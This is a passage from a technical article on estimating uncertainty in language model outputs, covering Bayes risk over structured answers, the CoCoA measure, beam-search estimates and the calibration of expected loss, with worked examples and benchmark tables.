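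A text embedding is a vector that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If every vector has length 1 and the mean of the samples' vectors is $\mu$, then an answer with vector $a$ has an expected cosine distance of $1 - \langle \mu, a \rangle$ from the samples. The Bayes risk is the minimum, $1 - \lVert \mu \rVert$, reached when $a$ points the same way as $\mu$. When all samples point the same way, their mean has length 1 and the Bayes risk is 0. When they point in different directions, the mean is shorter and the risk is higher. For two equally likely translations whose vectors are 60 degrees apart, the mean has length 0.87, so the Bayes risk is 0.13. Reaching that value requires a sentence whose vector lies halfway between them, and there may be no such sentence. Returning either translation would give an expected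 distance of 0.25.

Probability vectors suit questions where the right answer is a forecast. Suppose a model must give the chances of sun and rain tomorrow. If every response gives 50% to each, the responses agree and the Bayes risk is 0. If half the responses are certain of sun and the other half are certain of rain, the mean forecast is still 50% for each, but the Bayes risk is 0.69 nats. The entropy of the mean forecast is 0.69 nats in both cases. The Bayes risk subtracts the average entropy of the individual forecasts from this, which removes the uncertainty within each forecast and leaves only the disagreement between responses.

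### What a large or small Bayes risk guarantees

Let $\ell^*$ be the true answer. It is one of the elements over which the Bayes risk takes a minimum, so its average distance from the samples can't be smaller than that minimum:

$$R(x) \;\le\; \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid x)\, d(\ell^*, \ell).$$

The right-hand side is the expected distance between a random response and the truth. Tomov and colleagues conclude that if the Bayes risk is large, the model's responses are provably far from the truth on average.

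The first ocean example illustrates the bound. Tomov and colleagues count the Pacific and the Atlantic as the right answer. The five responses then have an average distance of 0.8 from the right answer, equal to the Bayes risk. But Alaska also has a coast on the Arctic Ocean. If the right answer includes the Arctic, the average distance is 1.0 and the bound still holds.

The bound applies to the samples, not to the response that the system returns. With the first right answer, the returned set {Pacific, Atlantic} is perfect even though the Bayes risk is 0.8. Similarly, if a model answers "Canberra" in 40% of its responses and spreads the rest over many other cities, the Bayes risk is 0.6 but the returned answer is right.

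A small Bayes risk guarantees nothing about either. A model that always answers "Sydney" has a small Bayes risk even when that answer is wrong, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge this "confidently wrong" case in an appendix. The bound can therefore justify distrusting the process that produced an answer, but not trusting the answer itself. Experiments have to test whether low values go with good answers.

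The bound also requires that the true answer be among the responses over which the minimum is taken. In the earlier building example, the Bayes risk was 50 when the system could return only 1900 or 1910. If the building really dates from 1905, a random response has an expected squared error of 25, which is less than the Bayes risk, so the bound fails.

Finally, the bound assumes a single true answer. Tomov and colleagues partly get around this by building the ambiguity into the answer's structure. When a question has several right answers, the single true answer is the set of them, and when a question asks about chances, it is a vector of probabilities.

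### How well the Bayes risk ranked answers

Tomov and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned open models: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 30 billion. They drew 20 responses per prompt at each model's default settings. They used trivia questions for single labels, questions with several answers for sets, news article summaries for graphs, Finnish-to-English translations for embeddings, and multi-answer questions with known answer probabilities for probability vectors.

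They compared the Bayes risk with sequence likelihood, semantic entropy, P(True) and several other measures, including the entropy over the structure. This entropy uses the same mapped responses as the Bayes risk but treats any two different elements as equally far apart.

On average over the four models, the Bayes risk ranked first among the measures on every structure except single labels, where it was competitive. The table gives the average PRR for the quality of answers from beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial responses while searching for a highly probable complete one.

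| Structure and quality measure | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Entropy over the structure | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels, exact match | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sets, Hamming distance | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Knowledge graphs, Hamming distance | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, cosine distance | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Probability vectors, divergence | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

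The last two columns differ only in their use of the distance, so comparing them shows what it adds. It adds nothing for single labels, where all wrong answers are equally wrong, and helps a little for sets. For graphs and embeddings, it accounts for nearly all of the success, because two translations that differ by a comma have different vectors, and the entropy counts them as different however close they are.

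This comparison favours the Bayes risk because the Bayes risk uses the same distance as the quality measure, and its competitors don't. Other quality measures are therefore a harder test. For translation, Tomov and colleagues also used COMET, a learned quality score. The Bayes risk had an average PRR of 0.32 on it, against 0.28 for CoCoA, the best competitor. For summaries, they used AlignScore, which rates factual consistency with a reference text, and the Bayes risk led 0.30 to 0.10.

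The expected-loss measure lost its lead when the graphs were judged by F1 instead of Hamming distance. It averaged 0.26, against 0.32 for a method that gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the meaning. Part of its large lead on Hamming distance may come from length, since a summary with many relations has more to disagree on and more to get wrong.

The Bayes risk's advantage was also less consistent on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B. It still ranked answers best for sets, and for graphs under both Hamming distance and F1. Other measures did better on translations and single labels, and CoCoA matched it on probability vectors. For single labels, CoCoA had a PRR of 0.55 and the Bayes risk 0.48.

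The best responses were often better than those from beam search. For questions with several answers, the distance from the true set fell from 0.89 to 0.73 for the smallest Gemma model and from 0.58 to 0.53 for the largest Qwen 3 model. The improvement was greatest where the responses varied most. F1 improved less, from 0.55 to 0.58 and from 0.695 to 0.698. For single labels there was almost no difference, because beam search usually finds the most common answer too.

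On the multi-answer questions, using fewer samples moved the best sets further from the truth and made the Bayes risk worse at ranking beam-search answers. Even so, a small number of samples produced better sets than beam search.

PRR uses only the order of the Bayes risks, so none of these results show whether the risks are the right size. Tomov and colleagues also divide the reported Hamming distances by the number of items in the true set, a number the system doesn't know when it answers.

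### Mapping errors and disputed losses

Every result above depends on the mapping from text to structure. Tomov and colleagues use a small language model to group single answers by meaning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to extract lists, and the tool KGGen to extract relations. They found these steps reliable, and the mapping failed for very few responses, which they discarded. But they checked this only for capable instruction-tuned models, which mostly answer in the requested format.

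A mapping can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose five responses all name the Atlantic, but the mapping treats "Atlantic" in three of them and "Atlantic Ocean" in the other two as different items. The Bayes risk under Hamming distance then rises from 0 to 0.8, as high as in the first ocean example. If the mapping instead merged two different answers, the measured uncertainty would be too low.

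Disagreement about the loss is harder to fix than extraction errors, because a better extraction tool won't settle whether leaving out an ocean is worse than listing a wrong one. People who disagree can still use the same samples, since changing the loss requires no new responses, and can check whether their losses lead to different answers.

People sometimes disagree about the correct answer, as reviewers do about the score a paper deserves. When Daheim and Gurevych asked Qwen3-14B to predict review scores, it gave nearly all its probability to a single score. The Bayes risk would then be close to 0 even for a paper that divides reviewers. Daheim and Gurevych recommend that datasets record several people's judgements of each item, so that researchers can account for this disagreement.

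Another problem arises when the user needs prose. An average of translation vectors isn't a translation, so Tomov and colleagues return the sampled translation whose vector is closest to it. The average vector was closer to the reference than the beam-search translation was, but returning a sampled translation lost this benefit, and COMET scores were practically unchanged. For summaries, they turn the best graph back into text by joining its relations with full stops. The result scored higher on AlignScore than the beam-search summaries did, but it is a string of bare statements like "Paris is capital of France". They recommend the method mainly for tasks where the structured answer is more useful than the text.

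### A loss that rules out compromises

One can also fit the loss to the task while keeping the responses as text. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, start from a problem with choosing a response by its average similarity to the samples. In their example, a customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and the prompt asks for either step-by-step instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Two sampled responses are instructions, three are emails, and one mixes the two. Average similarity selects the mixture because it partly resembles all the others, even though it is the only response that breaks the rule in the prompt.

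The same effect made 1905 the best date for the building. Whether such a compromise is acceptable depends on the task. If three lists each leave out one of three oceans, listing all three may be a sensible response, whereas half an email is of no use to anyone.

Eikema and colleagues propose three changes to the similarity measure:

- A cut-off sets every similarity below a threshold to a small constant or zero, so that responses of a different kind hardly count.
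- Clustering sorts the responses into groups and chooses the best response within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply the similarity of two responses by a second similarity, which reflects whether they are of the same kind.

These changes affect the uncertainty as well as which response is best. Suppose that 50% of a model's responses are emails, 40% are instructions and 10% are mixtures. Let the similarity be 0.8 between two responses of the same kind, 0.2 between an email and a set of instructions, and 0.6 between a mixture and either. If the loss is one minus the similarity, a mixture is best and the Bayes risk is 0.38. If a cut-off sets all similarities below 0.7 to zero, an email is best and the Bayes risk rises to 0.60. The model's probabilities are the same, but the risk is higher because a response of the wrong kind is now worth nothing to the user.

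To test how often ordinary similarity measures go wrong in this way, Eikema and colleagues had a model write 350,000 responses to 3,000 prompts. The responses to each prompt varied in a controlled way, by emotion, format or purpose in a conversation. They then checked whether the chosen response was also the best one in its group. It was in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, two standard measures. The cut-off raised these figures by 12 and 6 percentage points, while clustering and structure embeddings raised them by 28 to 39 points.

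The benefits were less consistent on ordinary instructions, where nobody had labelled the kinds of response. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, another language model compared the chosen responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cut-off increased the share of wins from 76% to 90%, a difference of 11 questions. In the second turn of the conversations, it reduced the share slightly, from 71% to 70%, and structure embeddings did best with 74%. On a larger benchmark, AlpacaEval, all the methods won 96% or 97% of comparisons with an older model, which left little room for improvement. Eikema and colleagues caution that language models used as judges can favour longer or more elaborate responses.

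## Where the model's own likelihood fits in

A task loss can also be stricter than most users would want, by counting every difference in wording as an error. Under this exact-match loss, a response $y'$ has the expected loss

$$L_x(y') = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y \neq y'\} = 1 - p(y' \mid x).$$

If the loss is exact match, the expected loss of an answer is one minus its sequence likelihood. Agreement between samples also comes from an expected loss, so although researchers often treat it and sequence likelihood as rival measures of confidence, the dispute is partly about which loss to use. Exact match is the right loss for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter. It is a poor loss for someone who wants to know a capital city, because the same correct answer can be worded in several ways.

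Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, use this loss to justify measuring uncertainty from one response instead of many. Their measure is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, of the most probable string. Using $-\log p$ instead of $1 - p$ doesn't change the order of the strings. The most probable string is hard to find among so many possible ones, so researchers approximate it by greedy decoding, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) explains.

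Greedy decoding can miss the most probable string. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, while after B there is only one. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a string with probability 0.3, although the string starting with B has probability 0.4. The expected loss of the greedy answer is 0.7, while the Bayes risk is 0.6.

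### Likelihood times disagreement

Vashurin and colleagues combine the two kinds of measure. Their method, CoCoA, multiplies a likelihood-based uncertainty $u$ by the average dissimilarity between the returned response $y_*$ and $M$ sampled responses:

$$U(y_* \mid x) = u(y_* \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y_*, y_i)\bigr).$$

The similarity $s$ runs from 0 to 1, so if the loss is $1 - s$, the second factor estimates the returned response's expected loss. The first factor is usually $-\log p(y_* \mid x)$, which is 0 for a string the model is certain to write and grows without limit as the string's probability approaches 0. Other versions divide this by the number of tokens, or instead use the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

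In the earlier example, three of the ten responses were "Sydney" and the other seven named Canberra in five wordings. If we treat the shares as probabilities and count two responses as similar only when they name the same city, the product is as follows.

| Returned answer | String probability | $-\log p$ | Dissimilarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| "Canberra" | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

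By likelihood alone, "Sydney" is the less uncertain answer. The product reverses the order because most of the samples disagree with "Sydney". Dissimilarity alone would give the same order as the product here, but likelihood matters when two answers have the same dissimilarity. If both have a dissimilarity of 0.3, an answer with string probability 0.6 gets a product of 0.15 and one with string probability 0.05 gets 0.90.

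The product is small whenever either factor is small. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest taking the larger factor instead, which would let through fewer doubtful answers.

Most of the computation goes into repeated sampling, which CoCoA Light avoids by predicting the dissimilarity from the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes internally for each token. Vashurin and colleagues sample responses to a set of training prompts and use them to calculate the dissimilarity for each greedy response. They then train a small neural network to predict that number from the greedy response's hidden states, averaged over a middle layer of the model. This training doesn't require answers labeled right or wrong. After training, the system generates one greedy response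 and multiplies its predicted dissimilarity by $u$. The training prompts, between 1,461 and 10,000 per dataset, came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so the results below don't show how well the predictor would work on unfamiliar tasks.

### How well the product ranks answers

Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. They used seven datasets: four for question answering, two for translation into English and one for news summarization. A language model trained to rate sentence similarity compared each model's greedy response with samples drawn at temperature 1. The table gives the PRR for Llama, with up to half the answers rejected, averaged over the datasets for each task.

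| Measure | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Dissimilarity | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Product (CoCoA) | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| Product with predicted dissimilarity (CoCoA Light) | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| P(True) | −0.064 | 0.042 | 0.058 |

The product also beat both of its factors on every task for the other two models. P(True) was of little use, with a PRR between −0.16 and 0.18 across the three models and three tasks. Vashurin and colleagues report no error bars because they argue that 21 combinations of model and dataset serve the same purpose as repeated runs.

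The product's lead on questions is small, and for Llama it comes almost entirely from one dataset. Dissimilarity alone beat the product on trivia (0.614 to 0.597) and on questions about a conversation (0.375 to 0.349), and the two were nearly equal on school mathematics. The product beat dissimilarity on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (0.485 to 0.391), but likelihood alone did even better there (0.508). Likelihood also beat the product on MMLU for Mistral and Falcon. Exact match is the right loss for these questions, and the likelihood of a one-letter answer has no sampling noise.

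Hobelsberger and colleagues found a less consistent advantage on an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7 and measured AUROC.

| Dataset | Sequence likelihood | Product | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.646 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.573 |
| Trivia | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.700 |
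| School mathematics | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.548 |

The product was slightly better on two datasets, tied on trivia and clearly worse on mathematics. Both measures ranked answers better than a single stated confidence on all four datasets.

Whether the likelihood helps also depends on which response the system returns. Vashurin and colleagues repeated their experiment with the most probable of the sampled responses instead of the greedy one. On questions, Llama's dissimilarity then had a PRR of 0.535, but multiplying it by $-\log p$ lowered this to 0.484. The multiplication also lowered the PRR for Mistral and Falcon. Much of the drop came from mathematics, where dissimilarity scored 0.793 for Llama and the product only 0.513. The most probable samples were right on just 26% of the mathematics problems, compared with 55% for greedy responses, probably because the highest probability often goes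 to a short response that skips the working. Dividing $-\log p$ by the number of tokens fixed this, raising the product's score to 0.925.

### Why disagreement fails on summaries

Dissimilarity alone had almost no value for ranking Llama's summaries, although it worked well on questions and translations. One possible reason is that the loss compares summaries with each other, while Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore to score their quality against the source article. If one summary of a factory closure gives the number of jobs lost and another gives the closing date, they differ a good deal, yet both can be faithful to the article. Summaries can also agree with each other while all misstating the article in the same way.

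Likelihood may avoid part of this problem because the article is in the prompt. If a summary makes a statement that the article doesn't support, the model may assign low probability to some of the statement's tokens, which lowers the summary's likelihood. Tomov and colleagues used the same distance for loss and quality, and found that expected loss ranked summaries well. This also fits the mismatch explanation.

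The quality of the samples may matter too. Llama's random summaries had an average AlignScore of 0.61, far below the 0.85 of its greedy ones, so the dissimilarity compared good summaries with much worse ones. The gap was about half as large for Falcon (0.73 against 0.84), and dissimilarity ranked Falcon's summaries more accurately, with a PRR of 0.226. Mistral had a large gap and a PRR of 0.051. Three models are too few to separate this explanation from the other.

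Vashurin and colleagues also tried AlignScore as the similarity between summaries. With $-\log p$ as the other factor, the product's score improved slightly for Mistral and Falcon but fell from 0.375 to 0.367 for Llama. Even a better similarity measure would compare the sampled summaries only with each other, not with the article.

### Whether the product is an expected task loss

Vashurin and colleagues present the product as an expected loss, with

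$$r(y', y \mid x) = u(y' \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - s(y', y)\bigr).$$

The algebra is valid because $u$ doesn't depend on the unknown correct response $y$, so it can be moved outside the average. But the task no longer determines the loss. Suppose two models both answer "Sydney", one with string probability 0.6 and the other with 0.05. Both mislead the user equally, but the loss is 0.51 for the first and 3.00 for the second.

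The product also isn't in the units of the task loss. "Canberra" has a dissimilarity of 0.3, so by the model's own probabilities, the city has a 30% chance of being wrong. We can compare that prediction with how often such answers are wrong. The product, 0.48, doesn't predict an error rate, a translation score or anything else the user could observe. One could multiply the observed loss by $u$ as well, but for any single answer $u$ would then cancel, leaving only a test of the dissimilarity.

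Using $1 - p$ for the first factor keeps the product between 0 and 1 but doesn't solve this. "Canberra" then gets $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, which is lower than the 30% chance of error. The product can never exceed the answer's dissimilarity, so it understates the expected task loss unless one of the factors is 0 or the likelihood is negligible.

This version also does badly on long texts. Two 30-token summaries with geometric mean token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 have $1 - p$ values of 0.9988 and 0.99998, so the first factor hardly distinguishes them. Their $-\log p$ values are 6.7 and 10.7. The two formulas rank answers identically on their own, but not after each is multiplied by a dissimilarity. On Llama's summaries, the product had a PRR of 0.031 with $1 - p$ and 0.378 with $-\log p$. Vashurin and colleagues describe the two formulations as similar overall, which is roughly true for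 questions but not for these summaries. The success on summaries therefore depends on the logarithm, which has no meaning as a task loss.

The missing units were a problem for Hobelsberger and colleagues, who wanted a confidence between 0 and 1. They cut off the highest 2% of the products and rescaled the rest to fit that range. The resulting confidence depends on which other questions are in the evaluation set, so adding harder questions can change an answer's confidence even if the answer and the model stay the same.

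The argument for the product is about ranking. Vashurin and colleagues argue that likelihood doesn't account for other wordings of the same answer, while comparing samples ignores the model's probabilities for the answer it returned. The product uses both likelihood and the comparison of samples and, unlike some earlier combinations, has no weight to tune. They also tried adding the two factors, but for Llama's translations from German, the sum had a PRR of 0.462, against 0.582 for the product and 0.456 for likelihood alone. The sum behaves much like likelihood because $-\log p$ can be far above 1 for a whole sentence, while dissimilarity can't.

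These are good reasons to use the product when the only goal is to decide which answers to check first. Anyone who needs to estimate how large the loss will be should keep the dissimilarity separate.

### Beam search instead of random samples

A better estimate of the dissimilarity may leave less for the extra factor to add. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, start from the fact that random samples of short answers are often identical. When Google's Gemma 3 4B answered trivia questions in two to four tokens, 30–50% of its samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search instead produces $M$ different strings $b_1, \ldots, b_M$ with high probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each string by its share of their total probability:

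$$\hat{L}_x(y_*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\bigl(1 - s(y_*, b_i)\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(b_j \mid x)}.$$

Here likelihood weights the possible correct responses, as it does in the definition of expected loss. CoCoA instead uses likelihood to change the loss.

In one of their examples, the model answered "breasts cancer" when asked what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. The model gave "tuberculosis" a probability of 0.154, more than any other string except "cancer", but none of the ten random samples contained it. Ten samples will miss an answer with that probability about 19% of the time. Beam search included "tuberculosis", and the estimated dissimilarity rose from 0.33 to 0.53.

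Beam search has its own error, because it ignores every string outside the beam. Let $m$ be the total probability of the strings in the beam, $\Delta$ the difference in average dissimilarity between strings inside and outside it, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the dissimilarity. The beam estimate has a smaller mean squared error than $M$ random samples if

$$(1 - m)\,|\Delta| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

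Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search must be more accurate than random sampling whenever the beam's total probability $m$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$. For ten strings this threshold is 0.842, which 23% of the trivia questions met. But the threshold assumes the largest possible value of $\sigma$, and a guarantee would need to hold for smaller values too. Suppose the beam has a total probability of 0.85, every string in it agrees with the answer, and every string outside it disagrees. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, an error of 0.15. Ten random samples have a typical error of only 0.11, so beam search can be less accurate even above the threshold, and the evidence in its favor comes from the experiments.

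Fadeeva and colleagues tested three models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on six question-answering datasets, with ten candidates per question. The table gives the average PRR for greedy answers when the first factor of the product is $-\log p$.

| Model | Sequence likelihood | Dissimilarity, random samples | Dissimilarity, beam search | Product, random samples | Product, beam search |
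|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.505 | **0.543** | 0.505 | 0.521 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.630 | **0.650** | 0.587 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.477 | **0.478** | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.404 | **0.426** |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.314 | **0.345** |
| Qwen 3 8B, tuned | 0.289 | 0.327 | **0.355** | 0.334 | 0.347 |

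Beam search improved the average for both measures on all six models. With beam search, dissimilarity alone ranked answers best on all three base models, so the likelihood factor no longer helped there. Several of these leads are within the reported margins of error, which are about 0.02 to 0.03 for most models and 0.06 for the tuned Qwen. On the base Gemma model, the version of the product that divides by length came within 0.001 of dissimilarity. P(True) averaged between −0.11 and 0.11 across the six models and did no better on tuned models than on base ones.

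The tuned Gemma model is an exception to the good results for dissimilarity. Even with beam search, dissimilarity ranked the model's answers worse than likelihood did. On trivia questions, beam search lowered the PRR of dissimilarity from 0.549 to 0.413.

Beam search needs token probabilities, but if a system already uses it to produce its answer, the extra candidates take almost no additional computation. About five candidates were enough on trivia questions. Their advantage over random samples disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues tested only short answers, so their results don't show whether beam search would help with translations or summaries.

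## What it means for expected loss to be calibrated

An expected loss predicts the loss that a user later observes, in the same units. If a model's expected loss is 0.3 on each of a hundred questions, someone can mark its answers and check whether the average loss is 0.3. For open-ended text, however, calibration has no agreed definition, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

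### From exact strings to similarities

Wang and Holmes start from a common definition that compares probabilities of exact responses. Divide the prompts into groups, and let $p_0(y' \mid x)$ be the true probability that $y'$ is the correct response to $x$. The model is calibrated if, for every group $g$ and every response $y'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y' \mid x) \mid g\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p_0(y' \mid x) \mid g\big].$$

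A model can fail this test for reasons that don't matter to the user. Suppose the answer key has "Canberra" and the model always writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The model gives the exact string "Canberra" a probability of 0 when the true probability is 1, so the mismatch is as large as possible even though every response is right. Any model that always writes longer responses than the answer key has the same problem.

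Wang and Holmes therefore compare similarity values instead of strings. For a candidate $y'$ and a similarity value $v$, they add up the probability of all responses $y$ whose similarity to $y'$ is $v$. The model's total should match the true one on average in each group:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(S(y', y) = v \mid x) \mid g\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p_0(S(y', y) = v \mid x) \mid g\big].$$

If the similarity is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise, both wordings of Canberra count towards the value 1, and the model passes.

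The choice of similarity determines how much weaker this condition is. If only identical strings have a similarity of 1, the condition at $v = 1$ is the same as the exact-string test. The character-based score that Wang and Holmes use for translation comes close to this, because a translation gets the top score only if it matches the reference almost letter for letter. A good translator with a slightly different style would fail the condition. Their error measure is less strict, because it compares only average losses.

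### Predicted loss against actual loss

Take all the prompts with Bayes risk $s$, and let $f(s)$ be the average loss of the returned responses when compared with the correct ones:

$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\hat{y}_x, y) \mid R(x) = s\big], \qquad y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x).$$

The model's expected loss is calibrated if $f(s) = s$ for every $s$ that occurs. The generalised ECE is the average gap:

$$\mathrm{gECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(s) - s\big|.$$

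Under 0–1 loss, $s$ is one minus the confidence and $f(s)$ is the error rate, so this is the ordinary ECE. Here is an example with 100 prompts.

| Prompts | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Gap | Contribution to gECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The generalised ECE is 0.09, although the predictions rank the three groups correctly. Over all 100 prompts, the average predicted loss is 0.31 and the average actual loss is 0.32, so comparing only these averages would miss almost all of the error.

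A model is overconfident when its responses turn out worse than it predicts, which means $f(s) > s$. In the example, it is overconfident on the 50 prompts with the lowest predicted loss and underconfident on the 20 with the highest. The preprint instead gives $f(s) < s$ for overconfidence, which would be right if $s$ and $f(s)$ were utilities. The predicted utility is $-s$ and the actual utility is $-f(s)$, so an overconfident model has $-f(s) < -s$. The preprint's reliability diagrams have the negated uncertainty on the horizontal axis, so overconfident points lie below the diagonal, as usual. On a plot of losses, they lie above it.

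The generalised ECE is on the same scale as the loss. Scoring translations from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 makes the ECE a hundred times larger, so a value for translation can't be compared with a value for trivia.

A constant prediction can bring both the ordinary and the generalised ECE to 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense contrast the ECE with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is lowest only when the probabilities are right. Suppose the losses in the example are all 0 or 1. Predicting 0.32 for every prompt gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.218. The model's own predictions have an ECE of 0.09 but a slightly better Brier score of 0.215, because they separate easy prompts from hard ones. Replacing each group's prediction with that group's actual average loss would lower the Brier score to 0.202.

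### A gap between the two conditions

In their preprint, last revised in October 2024, Wang and Holmes say that a generalised ECE of 0 follows from the similarity condition. If the condition holds in a group, any fixed response $y'$ has the same average loss in that group under the model's probabilities as under the true ones. They then substitute the chosen response $\hat{y}_x$ for $y'$. But the chosen response changes from prompt to prompt, so its two averages may differ even if they are equal for every fixed response.

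Suppose two prompts are equally common, one asking how a red coin will land and the other asking how a blue coin will land. Both coins are fair, but the model gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the red coin and 0.1 for the blue one. A wrong answer has a loss of 1.

| Prompt | Model's probability of heads | True probability | Chosen answer | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
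| Red coin | 0.9 | 0.5 | heads | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Blue coin | 0.1 | 0.5 | tails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both prompts have a Bayes risk of 0.1, so they belong to the same group. Within that group, heads and tails each have an average probability of 0.5, both under the model and in truth. The similarity condition therefore holds exactly, but the generalised ECE is 0.4. The model's errors cancel across the two prompts for "heads" and for "tails", but not for the answers it chooses, because on each prompt it chooses the answer whose probability it overestimates.

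The remedy is to require the condition to hold for the chosen response too, so that the similarity between $\hat{y}_x$ and the correct response has the right distribution in each group. Grouping prompts by their chosen response as well as their Bayes risk would also work, because every prompt in a group would then have the same response. This would put the two coins in separate groups and show the error on each.

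A more generous reading of the preprint also closes the gap. Its notation lets the set of candidates depend on the prompt, so the condition could cover every way of picking one candidate per prompt, including the model's own choices. But this condition is much stronger than calibration. Under exact match, with every response a candidate, it would require the model to have the right probabilities on every prompt. If we changed the pick on one prompt and kept all the others, the averages would still have to match, so the error in the model's probability would have to be the same for every response to that prompt. Since the model's probabilities and the right ones both sum to 1, that error would be 0.

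Because of the gap, passing the similarity test isn't enough to show that a model's expected losses are calibrated. The generalised ECE remains as useful, because it tests the chosen responses directly.

### Decisions based on the number

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration by what it allows people to do. Its example is a company that sells predictions about skin lesions to many clinics, each with its own treatments and losses. The predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of losses if a clinic can use them to calculate correctly, on average, what it will lose by following any rule that is optimal for some loss in the set. The clinic then knows its average loss in advance, and it can't do better by acting as if it had one of the other losses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025)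 calls such guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets".

A generalised ECE of 0 means that the predicted losses of the returned responses match their actual losses on average, but a better response may have been available. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while their true probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The model returns the first answer and correctly predicts an expected loss of 0.6, but the second answer would have had an expected loss of only 0.4.

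Calibration gives a no-regret guarantee for a simpler decision, whether to use the model's response or pay a fixed price for an expert's. The user consults the expert whenever the predicted loss exceeds the price. In the example with 100 prompts, at a price of 0.15, the user accepts the 50 responses with a predicted loss of 0.1. Their actual loss is 0.2 each, so the expert would have saved 0.05 per prompt. At a price of 0.6, the user sends the 20 prompts with a predicted loss of 0.7 to the expert, although the loss from the model's responses would have been only 0.5 each.

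Such mistakes happen only if the price lies between the predicted and the actual loss, and each adds at most the gap between them to the user's regret. The user's average regret therefore can't exceed the generalised ECE, here 0.09, whatever the price. Gopalan and colleagues describe a similar link for yes-or-no outcomes. Over all suitably bounded losses, the largest possible gain from correcting the predictions is between the square of the ECE and the ECE itself, up to constant factors.

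For 0–1 loss, Zhao and colleagues proved that ordinary confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either give an answer or say "I don't know" and take a fixed loss. They call such choices a tiny subset of the decisions people face. They also warn that all such guarantees are averages over a population and don't apply to individual decisions.

Calibration for every possible loss would require every predicted probability distribution to match the true one, and the data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, decision calibration, which considers only decision-makers who have a limited number of actions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later found that decision calibration needs only a moderate amount of data but is computationally inefficient even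 for two actions. These results apply to fixed lists of classes, which free text doesn't have. The generalised ECE is practical because it tests only one loss and one way of choosing a response, so changing the loss requires a new test.

### When the decision comes later

Sometimes a text only informs a later decision. For example, a doctor may read a model-written case note and choose a treatment the next day. A measure of how similar sampled notes are wouldn't show how much harm a wrong treatment would do.

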